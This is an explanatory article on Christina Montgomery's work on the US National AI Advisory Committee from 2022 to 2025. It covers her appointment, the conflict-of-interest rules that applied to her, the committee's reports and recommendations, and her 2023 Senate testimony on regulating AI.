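# Christina Montgomery on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2025

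## The committee and Montgomery's appointment in 2022

In April 2022, the US Department of Commerce named Christina Montgomery as one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an unpaid outside panel that advises the President on artificial intelligence (AI). She was then IBM's chief privacy officer and the chair of its AI Ethics Board, and had worked at the company for almost three decades. She holds a bachelor's degree from Binghamton University and a law degree from Harvard, and described herself to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) as "a lawyer who studied English in college". Her earlier posts at IBM included managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary to the board of directors, according to a speaker biography, the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Christina Montgomery*. She was secretary to the board in 2015 and moved to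 the privacy post about four years later, as Bryant reported in *IBM’s CPO ‘on the cutting edge’ of technology in privacy*. The multidisciplinary AI Ethics Board governs IBM's AI ethics policies and practices. Most biographies describe Montgomery as its chair, but a later one, NACD's *Christina Montgomery*, describes her as its creator and co-chair. In 2022 she also sat on the AI Commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby. The commission was preparing its own policy recommendations for the government. By 2023 she also held advisory seats at two privacy policy groups, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Center for Information Policy Leadership.

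### What Congress asked of the committee

Congress ordered the committee's creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The Act set up a federal program, the National AI Initiative, to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate research among the civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also provided for the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office to coordinate that work. The committee was to advise the President and this office.

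Congress listed thirteen subjects for that advice, now in the U.S. Code under *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Six concern the Initiative itself: its progress, its management, the balance of its funding, its strategic plan, whether it needs updating, and how its resources could improve government operations such as health care and disaster recovery. Two are US competitiveness and the science of AI, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Another two are workers whom AI may displace or help to retrain, and the benefits of AI for urban, tribal and rural regions. Two more are whether the Initiative adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety and security issues, and the oversight of AI systems, including responsibility when an AI system breaks existing law. The last is cooperation with allies on research, standards and compatible regulation.

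Montgomery's own field was a fairly small part of the committee's work. Almost half of the list covers how well the government was running its own AI program. On oversight, Congress asked for advice on "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches" without choosing between them. Congress also required a separate subcommittee on AI in law enforcement.

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, the committee's founding document, required it to function "solely as an advisory body". NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that administers the committee. The section of the Act that created the committee does not require the President to follow its advice or respond to it. Congress did require the committee to report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year of the Act, and at least once every three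 years after that. The first deadline passed in January 2022, before the committee had any members, and its first report came out in May 2023.

The committee also had modest resources. NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year on it, including travel and meetings, plus the working time of one and a half employees. A NIST official called or approved every meeting and approved the agenda. When the department renewed the charter in September 2024, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) put the estimate at $750,000 and two employees. That was still little for a panel of more than two dozen people who had full-time jobs elsewhere and thirteen subjects to cover.

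### From the call for nominations to the first meeting

Commerce opened nominations on 8 September 2021 with the *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) in the Federal Register. Anyone could nominate a candidate with that person's consent. The notice barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity and set a deadline of 25 October. By then 487 nominations had arrived, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). The call also covered the law enforcement subcommittee, so the 487 may not all have been for the same seats.

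Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo was responsible for choosing the members. The Act required her to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific bodies, and the defense and law enforcement communities, and to seek a range of expertise, sectors and regions. Officials then vetted the selected candidates for security risks and conflicts of interest. Each candidate had to file a financial disclosure statement and certify that they were neither a registered lobbyist nor a foreign agent. On 14 April 2022, the department announced the 27 members, who were appointed for three-year terms. The announcement described them as nominees of the public but did not identify who had nominated Montgomery or any other member.

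NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists more members from industry than from any other sector. Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Salesforce, the AI developer Anthropic and IBM, and a thirteenth, Victoria Espinel, led BSA, the software industry's trade association. Seven came from universities, including the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale of Brooklyn Law School. Six came from nonprofits, including Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society. One came from organized labor, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions. The chair, Miriam Vogel, ran EqualAI, a nonprofit that works against bias in AI, and the vice chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. The Act also names federal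 laboratories and disability rights organizations as sources of members, but the list shows no one from either. Membership fell to 26 in October 2022, when Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned to take a post at Commerce.

The committee first met on 4 May 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Raimondo and Alondra Nelson, the acting head of the White House science office, spoke at the meeting, and Vogel formally established the law enforcement subcommittee. MeriTalk reported that Vogel also announced five working groups and that each member would serve on two.

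Some accounts date the committee to 2021 and others to 2022. Raimondo announced on 8 September 2021, in the U.S. Department of Commerce release *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, that the department had established it, but the charter that legally created it was signed on 13 September. *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board*, from the news site Nextgov, dates the committee to late 2021. The members' own report gives April 2022, the month they were appointed, and the IAPP's biography *Christina Montgomery* also gives 2022. The 2021 date is better for the committee's legal creation and the 2022 date for the start of its work, since it had no members for its first seven months.

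### What the rules meant for an IBM executive

The charter provides for two kinds of outside member. Those the Secretary appoints for their own expertise serve as special government employees, part-time federal advisers who keep their outside jobs but must obey federal conflict-of-interest rules. Those the Secretary appoints to speak for a particular interest serve as representatives. According to NAIAC, all the first members served as special government employees, chosen in their individual capacity. They were unpaid but could claim travel expenses.

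Formally, Montgomery did not sit as IBM's delegate, and her votes were her own. But her employer was still relevant to her selection. Congress had asked for members from "companies across diverse sectors", and the department listed "IBM Corporation" beside her name.

The status brought members under the conflict-of-interest rule in section 208 of the federal criminal code. Unless an exception applies or the government grants a waiver, a member may not deliberate or vote on a matter in which the member, a spouse, a minor child or an employer has a financial interest. Without an exception or waiver, the rule would have kept an IBM vice president out of much of the committee's business, because many possible rules on AI affect what IBM sells.

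An exemption for advisory committees largely solves that problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), a special government employee on such a committee may work on a matter "of general applicability" that affects their outside employer, provided it affects the employer only as one of a class. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* ranks this as the most significant exception open to committee members.

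In one of the regulation's examples, a chemist at a drug company may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials although the company is developing such a vaccine, because the standards will bind every developer. In another, a university employee may not help evaluate that university's work on a cancer drug grant, because the evaluation concerns only that institution.

By the same reasoning, Montgomery could help draft advice that companies should test risky AI systems before selling them, since IBM would be one of many firms affected. She could not help judge an IBM contract. A proposal with only a handful of likely beneficiaries would be harder to classify. A neighboring exemption, for university staff on leave, uses the same test of a "special or distinct effect". In the regulators' example for that exemption, the employee has to stay out of a grant program because only two or three universities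 are likely to win grants.

The exemption covers an interest that comes from having a job at a company, but not shares in that company. In the regulators' example, an engineer with $20,000 of stock in a defense contractor may not work on committee matters that affect the firm without a waiver or a separate exemption for securities. Any IBM shares Montgomery owned would have raised the same question. The 2024 charter states that special government employees must complete ethics training and file a financial disclosure form every year, but the form is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it to see what a member owned. The issue remained throughout her three-year term because IBM employed her until she moved to General Motors in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025).

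Without such an exemption, the committee would have struggled to use the twelve company employees whom Commerce had just appointed. The charter also allows for recusals by defining a quorum as a majority of the members who have no conflict on the matter at hand, so the committee can still act if a few members step aside.

All of these rules concern money and do not cover an employer's policy views. Well before the committee began its work, IBM publicly supported what it called "precision regulation", a version of risk-based regulation, in which legal duties depend on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. Montgomery set this out as IBM's view in the October 2022 interview with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A recommendation for risk-based rules across the whole industry would affect IBM as part of a class, so she was probably free to argue for IBM's position within the committee. Agreement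 between the committee and IBM is weak evidence of her influence, because other members may have held the same view for their own reasons.

The charter also bars members from mentioning their membership in personal statements without a disclaimer that the views are their own, and not those of the committee, NIST, the President or a list of departments. Four of Montgomery's fellow members followed the rule when they republished a joint statement in Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, which opens with such a disclaimer. The rule is less clear about statements an executive makes for a company, which are neither personal nor made for the committee. In the Chamber interview, the Chamber's staff brought up Montgomery's NAIAC seat in their introduction. Her answers are about IBM and the Chamber's own commission, so it would be a mistake to count them as positions she took on the committee.

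The committee's own texts are no easier to attribute. Working groups drafted material, but only the full committee could adopt it and send it to the President. The members noted in their first report that the collective work did not necessarily represent each person's complete opinion, or that of their organizations. A recommendation is therefore good evidence of what the committee wanted, but much weaker evidence of what any one member thought. Signed statements and the record of the meetings, which were generally open to the public, are better evidence of Montgomery's own part.

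### The NIST framework

NIST, which administered the committee, also published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 under a mandate from Congress. The framework offers organizations guidance on finding and managing an AI system's risks throughout the system's life, and the committee later based several recommendations on it. Under the framework's definition, which NAIAC adopted for its first report, a trustworthy AI system works dependably and safely, withstands attacks and faults, and protects privacy. People can understand how it reaches its results, someone is accountable for them, and its developers and users manage harmful bias. The framework is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it, as Nextgov pointed out in *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023).

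## The first year: the report of May 2023 and Montgomery's own statement

In its first year, the committee worked in five groups, and each member sat on two. Montgomery joined Leadership in Trustworthy AI, chaired by Victoria Espinel of BSA, and Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity, led by Trooper Sanders, head of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust. The groups took briefings from federal agencies and outside experts and drafted text for the full committee. The committee released a draft report in spring 2023, which several members discussed at a Brookings Institution panel, as Government Technology reported. The final version is dated May 2023 but was not announced until 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

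NAIAC presented the report as the consensus of its 26 members. It contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 |
| Leadership in Research and Development | 3 | 3 |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | 2 | 6 |
| International Cooperation | 4 | 5 |

Sixteen of the 24 actions come under the two themes that match Montgomery's groups. Little can be inferred from this about her own contribution, because five groups contributed to four themes and no action carries a member's name. A few proposals can be linked to other members' earlier work, but none can be linked to Montgomery's in the same way. The figures on how poorly agencies had followed earlier AI orders come from a paper that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the committee, wrote with Christie Lawrence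 and Isaac Cui. The plan for a digital service academy comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Yll Bajraktari, another committee member, had been executive director.

### The actions on trustworthy AI

The first action was to get more organizations to use the voluntary NIST framework. The committee wanted an executive order directing at least three agencies to apply it and report within a year on the benefits and difficulties. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the National AI Initiative Office or another body would then review the results and consider wider use. The committee suggested encouraging private companies to use the framework through training, procurement policy and conditions on federal funding. For example, OMB could guide agencies to ensure their contractors had adopted the framework or something similar. This would have made the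 framework close to compulsory for companies that sell to the government, though not for most others.

Much of the theme concerns how the government is organized. The National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence it had run on the equivalent of three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere in government. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent employees. It also asked the President to appoint a US chief technology officer, a post that had been vacant throughout the Biden administration.

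Two of the proposed bodies were new. A Chief Responsible AI Officer, in OMB or the National AI Initiative Office, would ensure that agencies followed the government's principles for trustworthy AI. An Emerging Technology Council, perhaps chaired by the Vice President, would bring cabinet secretaries together and give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security. The committee offered these as alternative ways to organize AI leadership, because the right choice depended on relationships inside the White House. Neither would have regulated private companies.

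The committee wanted every major agency to have a senior official in charge of AI. Ho and his coauthors had found that 36 of 40 agencies had not published the plans for regulating AI that a 2019 executive order required. Of 23 large agencies known to be using AI in 2020, 13 had not published an AI use case inventory, the required list of how an agency uses AI. The committee blamed part of this on a lack of funding. Congress had authorized more than $1 billion for AI work at NIST and other agencies in fiscal year 2021 but had not appropriated all of it. The committee asked for "sufficient sustained" funding for NIST but did not give a figure.

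The committee was more specific about civil rights. The Justice Department's budget listed one attorney for its program on civil rights and AI, and the department had asked for 24 staff, 15 of them attorneys. The committee backed an increase of at least $4.45 million. It also considered how to get evidence from companies. People who suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them usually cannot see its data or how it treats different groups, so they struggle to make even a plausible case in court. In antitrust cases and cases of fraud against the government, Justice Department lawyers could already issue civil investigative demands, which are orders that make a company hand over documents. The committee recommended finding out whether this power "would be helpful" in discrimination cases, but did not ask Congress to grant it.

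### The actions on the workforce

The workforce theme begins with federal labor market data, which came largely from national surveys. These were too slow and too coarse to show workers which skills employers in their region wanted. The committee asked the Labor Department to collect more local, real-time data, with privacy rules as strict as the Census Bureau's. It also wanted the department to study gig workers, including how the work affects their health and how technology could harm them.

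The other five actions concern the government's shortage of people who understand AI. One agency alone had reported more than 2,000 open posts that required digital skills. The largest proposal was a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled on the military academies. Its first class would have 500 students, who would work for the government for five years in return for their education. The security commission had designed a technical curriculum, and NAIAC added social science and public administration. For existing staff, the committee proposed new career tracks in AI and a basic course like Finland's *Elements of AI*. A reserve corps could bring in outside experts for up to 38 days a year.

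On immigration, the members pointed out that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, while the H-1B, the main skilled-worker visa, was capped at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. They recommended lowering barriers but did not propose a new cap.

Almost all of this is about supplying skills, with much less on how employers use AI to manage their current workers. Four members objected to that gap in their own statement.

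### What Montgomery signed

Ten members added personal statements to the report, six individually and four jointly. Montgomery's statement is the best evidence from the first year of her views as a member, because it is the only part of the report she alone signed.

Montgomery wrote that people must first settle the purpose of a new technology, and sometimes also ask "whether we should build it at all". She thought generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had made the question more urgent than ever. She described how she had been asking it at IBM. The company had argued for risk-based regulation, adopted internal practices for responsible AI, and promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with IBM and Microsoft among the first signatories.

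The question about whether to build is the most interesting part, because the answer can be no. IBM had answered no at least once. In her Senate testimony the same month, Montgomery said that its AI Ethics Board had been central to the decision to withdraw the company's general-purpose facial recognition products. The committee similarly recommended that government agencies first ask whether AI is the right tool. The difficulty is that in Montgomery's examples the company itself decides, through its own board and a pledge that nobody can enforce. Risk-based regulation is the only item on her list that would involve an outside authority, and she did not say in the statement what such rules should require.

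In her statement, Montgomery praised the committee's effort and its diversity of perspectives, and otherwise wrote mostly about IBM. The statement shows that she brought IBM's approach to the committee. She did not single out any of the 24 actions, whereas Espinel used her own statement to argue for the pilot of the NIST framework, and Jack Clark of Anthropic used his to argue for better measurement of AI.

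### The four members who wanted a rights-based approach

Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, who each shared a working group with Montgomery, signed the joint statement. They were pleased with many of the recommendations but thought the committee lacked a foundation. They had argued for a rights-based approach, which starts from the civil and human rights that policy must protect. Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, nonbinding principles that the White House science office published in October 2022. They called the report's citation of the Blueprint "insufficient" and wanted the United States to put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns".

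They also listed what was missing. They wanted Congress to pass privacy legislation and then build a wider system of accountability, including public interest audits in which affected people take part, and ways to put harms right. They wanted the committee to work on protections for low-wage workers whom algorithms hire, fire and monitor, and to take up AI in criminal justice, which the first report left out. The chair and vice chair explained in their opening letter that this subject belonged to the Law Enforcement Subcommittee, whose members had only recently won approval, a year after Vogel formally established it. The four's wording hardened slightly before publication, from evidence of AI's "societal impact" in the draft text that Data & Society republished to "societal impacts and harms" in the final report.

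The disagreement with Montgomery is narrower than it looks. The committee's introduction lists its core beliefs as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that an automated system is in use, and recourse to a human. These are essentially the Blueprint's five principles, though the introduction doesn't call them that. IBM supported a national privacy law and compulsory impact assessments, which study how a system could affect the public. The four wanted both too, but they wanted the assessments to include ways to repair the harm.

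Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applicants. The Justice Department had already seen this practice discriminate against Black and Hispanic renters, and both sides would treat the case as serious. Under IBM's proposals, the company would test the system for bias and attest to having done so. The four would also want outsiders and tenants involved in the audit, and a remedy for anyone it scored unfairly.

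The two approaches also differ in principle. Montgomery described risk-based regulation as a balance between AI's potential and its risks, and her statement refers to harms, trust and obligations, but not to rights. A balance can in theory favor a system that is very useful and occasionally unfair. Someone who starts from rights would not let the landlord's savings count against a tenant's right to equal treatment. Discrimination law already forbids that trade-off in housing, so the two approaches probably differ most where the law offers less protection, as with the monitoring of workers.

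The four's phrase about corporate concerns is also relevant to the committee's own makeup, since company employees held 12 of the 26 seats. The four wrote of the "immense concentration of money, data, compute, and talent" in AI companies. They asked for more public debate, not for fewer company members, and did not accuse their colleagues of serving their employers. O'Sullivan herself ran an AI company, Parity, so the split was not simply between industry and everyone else. None of the company members answered the four in their own statements. The closest to a reply is the opening letter, in which Vogel and Manyika pledged the committee to rules compatible with "democratic values, civil liberties, and universal human rights".

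Some of the recommendations would not have pleased the largest companies. The committee supported a national research resource that would give academics and small firms access to computing power and data, and in doing so warned against further centralizing power within industry. Several members worked for companies that sell cloud computing, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. If the number of members from industry did influence the report, it more likely affected what was left out. None of the 24 actions would place a general legal duty on the private companies that build or use AI. Another, more innocent explanation for this is that the committee was writing mainly for the President, who needs Congress to create most such duties.

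### Montgomery before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Montgomery testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned her NAIAC seat when he introduced her, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). But she spoke as an IBM officer, and she mentioned neither NAIAC nor the NIST framework in her written testimony.

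In that text, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked Congress to adopt precision regulation and to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. A wrench, she wrote, can help to assemble a desk or an airplane, and the rules for those products depend on the use and not on the wrench. She proposed four things:

- stricter rules for riskier uses, so that a system that supports decisions on credit or housing faces more than a chatbot that recommends restaurants
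- clear official guidance on which uses count as high-risk
- disclosure to people who are dealing with an AI system, and disclosure by developers of how a model performs and what data they trained it on
- compulsory impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias

She added that companies "must have (or be required to have)" a lead official for AI ethics and an ethics board or something similar. In the shorter spoken version, she said companies must have these but left out "or be required to have".

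Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main problem with this approach. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify a general-purpose system by its use. Hirono's time ran out before Montgomery could respond. Montgomery's written proposals partly meet the objection, because they would require developers to disclose training data and performance however their customers used the model. But disclosure is a fairly light duty and would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous system.

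BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that both Altman and Montgomery called for heavier regulation. They disagreed about who should regulate AI. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, and she answered, "I don't think so". Asked whether AI tools should need a license, she said "some of them, potentially, yes", but Graham interrupted before she could explain which. She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators could act now, and agreed with him that they lacked money and powers. Then Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialized agency, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes."

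The last answer is hard to reconcile with the first. When Booker pressed her, she spoke of giving Congress the skills and resources to oversee AI, which is much less than creating a new agency. In a later opinion piece for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to use the regulators it had and "not create something new from scratch". It makes sense to treat the article's view as IBM's position and her reply to Booker as a concession under questioning.

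She also appeared to change her position on lawsuits. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue AI companies over harm. When Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care Montgomery had supported would fit this idea, she said, "Yes, that's exactly right". Three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she wrote that IBM wanted the rules enforced through expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". At the hearing, she may have meant only to agree about the duty of care. In the written answers, she also called for federal rules to override state laws on the same subject and said that AI did not need a new liability framework.

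The committee's report has much in common with IBM's position. In their opening letter, Vogel and Manyika wrote that AI governance must start from the risks and benefits of a system in a particular use, which is close to precision regulation. The committee wanted to strengthen existing civil rights enforcers, and IBM similarly wanted to rely on existing regulators. The committee also wanted a senior AI official in each agency, much as IBM wanted one in each company. The proposed Emerging Technology Council does not conflict with Montgomery's opposition to a new agency, since the council would only coordinate policy.

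IBM went further than the committee by asking Congress to make impact assessments and disclosure compulsory for private companies, while the committee relied on encouragement, contracts and grants. Montgomery also named law enforcement, a subject the committee had put off, as a high-risk use that needs robust bias testing. She told Coons that the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, made "a ton of sense", whereas the committee described the draft without endorsing it.

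The committee differed most clearly from IBM on enforcement. It did not recommend overriding state AI laws or ruling out private lawsuits, as IBM wanted, and it took no position on licensing. Nothing in the report suggests that Montgomery persuaded the committee to adopt IBM's views on these points. IBM also differed somewhat from the four members, who wanted people to have a way to seek redress for harm AI had done to them. The four did not specify lawsuits, but IBM's plan would have left individuals largely dependent on a regulator to take up their case under the new rules.

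## Recommendations and recorded votes, June 2023 to early 2025

After its first report, the committee stopped saving its advice for one annual document. It had held three public meetings to prepare that report. From June 2023 it met in public nearly every month and issued short papers between meetings, as the members explained in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). Generative AI was the main reason. It was developing so fast that the committee wanted to work on shorter time frames, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*.

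The committee's recommendations are its formal advice, while its findings, statements and explanatory guides are "non-decisional". The archive in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) contains 19 papers with recommendations, dated from August 2023 to September 2024. The second annual report had no section for members' own statements, so Montgomery did not have the chance to set out her views that she'd had in 2023.

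The committee heard from many more outsiders. Civil rights groups and unions spoke in June 2023. In August, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke on a panel with Francesca Rossi, a colleague of Montgomery's at IBM.

### Montgomery's working groups

In June 2023 the committee replaced its five working groups with nine. Montgomery joined the one on AI regulation and executive action, but it is unclear whether she joined any of the other eight. By April 2024 the committee had merged the nine into five. Montgomery co-chaired the Safety, Trust, and Rights group with Janet Haven and Daniel Ho, a more senior role than she had in the first year. She was also an ordinary member of the International Collaboration group, led by Victoria Espinel and Navrina Singh of the AI governance company Credo AI. She still held both positions in January 2025, according to NAIAC (2025), although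 the first group was by then called Rights, Trust and Safety.

Haven, who co-chaired the group with IBM's Montgomery, had criticized the committee's first report and signed the four members' call for a rights-based approach in 2023. Liz O'Sullivan, another of the four, was also in the group, as were Paula Goldman of Salesforce and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft. The co-chairs were now jointly responsible for much of the committee's work on rights and safety. The group's subjects included workers' rights, AI safety and the transparency of training data.

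### The guide to regulating AI

NAIAC's regulation group published its guide, *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, in July 2023, two months after Montgomery's Senate testimony. She was one of nine members named in it. The group stressed that the guide made no recommendations and did not represent the full committee's views.

The group complained that people who called for AI regulation often did not make clear which harm they wanted to prevent. It listed nine possible harms without ranking them, ranging from inaccurate or biased systems to job losses, pollution and a threat to humanity's survival. A measure that helps with one can make another worse. For example, a tax on energy-intensive computing would discourage pollution, but researchers may need more computing power to find and fix errors in AI systems. People worried about human survival might want to restrict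 access to computing power, while those worried about foreign competition might want to expand it at home.

It then described ten kinds of intervention, including licenses, audits, compulsory disclosure, bans and subsidies. It stayed neutral on the two questions that had divided Montgomery and Sam Altman in the Senate, licensing and a new AI agency. Licenses can raise standards but can also protect established companies and shut others out of research. A new agency might have more technical expertise, but existing regulators know their own fields better, so Congress would need to settle how the new agency and existing regulators would work together.

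To show that risk depends on use, which is the main idea behind precision regulation, the group quoted a paper Montgomery had written for IBM with Rossi and Joshua New. In the paper's example, a system that recommends TV shows may do little harm, whereas one that screens job applications can greatly affect a person's economic opportunities.

But the group also explained why such rules are hard to write. An employer could use a language model to decide whom to hire, and a job seeker could use the same model to find suitable openings. Both uses concern employment, but the risks are very different. Developers of general-purpose models may not know at release how customers will use them. Senator Hirono had raised much the same problem with Montgomery in May. The group added in a footnote that the premise of risk regulation "can also be contested".

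Montgomery therefore put her name to a fairly candid account of the weaknesses in her own company's approach, though she may not have agreed with every line. The group also included Haven, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, who had all signed the rights-based statement, and a neutral guide may have been all its members could agree on.

The committee moved toward the rights-based approach in its formal advice in October 2023, when it recommended that agencies apply the NIST framework in a "rights-respecting" way. Each agency would define algorithmic discrimination in its own field and build the technical skills to act against it. A separate working group had done the preparatory work, and whether Montgomery took part is unknown.

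### Existential risk

Also in October 2023, the committee published a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk*. The members wrote that arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

They proposed no action and gave no view on how likely such a disaster is. They also did not add the reverse warning, that present harms should not distract the government from preparing for worse ones. The committee did discuss graver dangers in NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), issued the same month, which covered threats to global security as well as to jobs, privacy and civil liberties.

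At least one outside group wanted much more urgency. On 18 October, the day before the committee met, Thomas Larsen, head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, wrote to urge its members to develop a deep understanding of the risks and act "in the coming months" (Larsen, 2023). The group's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out that Congress had asked the committee for advice on progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outperform people at an extremely wide range of tasks.

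The statement carries no signatures or vote count, so it is not evidence of Montgomery's own view.

### Reporting harm after release

Advanced AI models are hard to regulate because nobody fully understands their risks. To address this, the committee recommended a pilot system in November 2023 for reporting adverse events, meaning harm that happens once a system is in use. Developers, organizations that deploy AI, and ordinary users could all file reports.

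Health care and transportation have long had systems for reporting adverse events. Ho, who co-chaired the regulation group, later made the case at greater length in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a Stanford HAI paper he wrote with three colleagues. They argue that many risks depend on the context in which people use a model, so developers can't find them all by testing it before release. If a hospital's AI tool gave dangerous advice about a drug, a report could warn other hospitals that use the same model, and enough reports could show regulators a pattern. The paper also points out that private companies currently hold most of the information on how their systems perform after release.

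The committee's summary describes a system that would let people report harm but mentions no duty to report it. If reporting were voluntary, a company could withhold its most embarrassing failures, though its users might still report some of them.

A month earlier, the committee had proposed a related body, the AI Lead Rapid Response Team, which several agencies would sponsor. *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (NAIAC, 2023) models the team on the government's response to cybersecurity problems. The team would catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities and test models, but only for risks unique to AI.

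### The AI Safety Institute

In late 2023, the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST for testing and evaluating AI. The committee supported it but worried that it would depend too heavily on outsiders. The institute was forming a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, whose members would contribute voluntarily. In *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023), the committee wrote that consortium members should not be the only leaders of "sensitive and mission critical" work, and that the institute should set the research agenda and do important parts of the research itself.

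This would require full-time researchers, computing power and a reliable budget. The committee did not name a sum, but its comparisons suggest it had a large one in mind. The United Kingdom had announced an initial £100 million for its institute, and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research received roughly $100 million. The committee also pointed to ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious health research with an annual budget of $2.6 billion.

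The committee also suggested that the institute develop standards for labeling AI-generated content and methods for auditing AI systems. It suggested a "safe harbor" in which companies could share information about failures and safety practices.

The committee wanted a neutral agency to lead this research, even though many members worked for companies that might have preferred to lead it themselves. No authors are named, and Montgomery's role is unknown.

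### Two papers from Montgomery's group

Montgomery's role is clearer in *AI Safety*, which NAIAC published in May 2024. She is one of six named contributors, and the Safety, Trust, and Rights group helped prepare the paper. It draws on two panels of experts who spoke to the committee on 5 March. One of them, Tamara Kneese, worked for Haven's organization, Data & Society.

The members thought policymakers risked defining AI safety too narrowly. A system can be unsafe because it makes errors, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin. It can also do exactly what its user wants and still cause harm, for example by writing convincing phishing messages. Engineers therefore can't establish whether a model is safe without considering who will use it and how. The paper compares this with disasters such as Chernobyl and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, in which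 human and organizational failings mattered as well as technical ones.

They also wanted better evidence. They cited Georgetown University figures that put safety research at about 2 percent of all AI research, and another study that found 86 percent of generative AI evaluations examined what a system could do, not how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The committee recommended that the Safety Institute cover both immediate and long-term risks, and both simple automated systems and the most advanced models. It also asked for substantial federal research funding, again without giving a figure.

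According to the paper, experts disagreed over how much advanced or openly released models add to the danger of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The members described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", but still counted preparing for them as part of AI safety. They cited a statement by the journalist Julia Angwin for the claim that there was little evidence of companies checking their models' effects on society, and in the same footnote pointed to Angela Jiang of OpenAI for a different view.

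This broad definition suited both sides of the earlier argument. IBM wanted rules to depend on how people use AI, and Haven and O'Sullivan wanted more attention to the people it affects, so it is impossible to tell from the text who shaped the definition. Still, the paper is the best evidence that Montgomery helped produce formal committee advice, because the other papers were either anonymous or explicitly not recommendations.

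The group's other paper concerned a conflict between privacy and civil rights. Privacy rules limit the personal data that agencies collect, but agencies need some of that data to check for discrimination. If a benefits office doesn't know its applicants' race, it can't easily tell whether its software wrongly rejects more Black applicants than white ones. In February 2024, the group told the committee that it was planning a recommendation on the conflict, and in May the committee issued one on data challenges and privacy protections for civil rights in government. As IBM's chief privacy officer, Montgomery had expertise in the subject, but so did Ho, who had studied the same conflict in federal agencies.

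### The Law Enforcement Subcommittee

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee, which Congress had required, began work in August 2023. It had ten members, led by Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida. The members included a deputy to a Miami police chief, an attorney from the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of AI at Palantir, which sells data software. The subcommittee could not send advice to the President on its own, so it submitted proposals to the full committee, which debated and voted on them.

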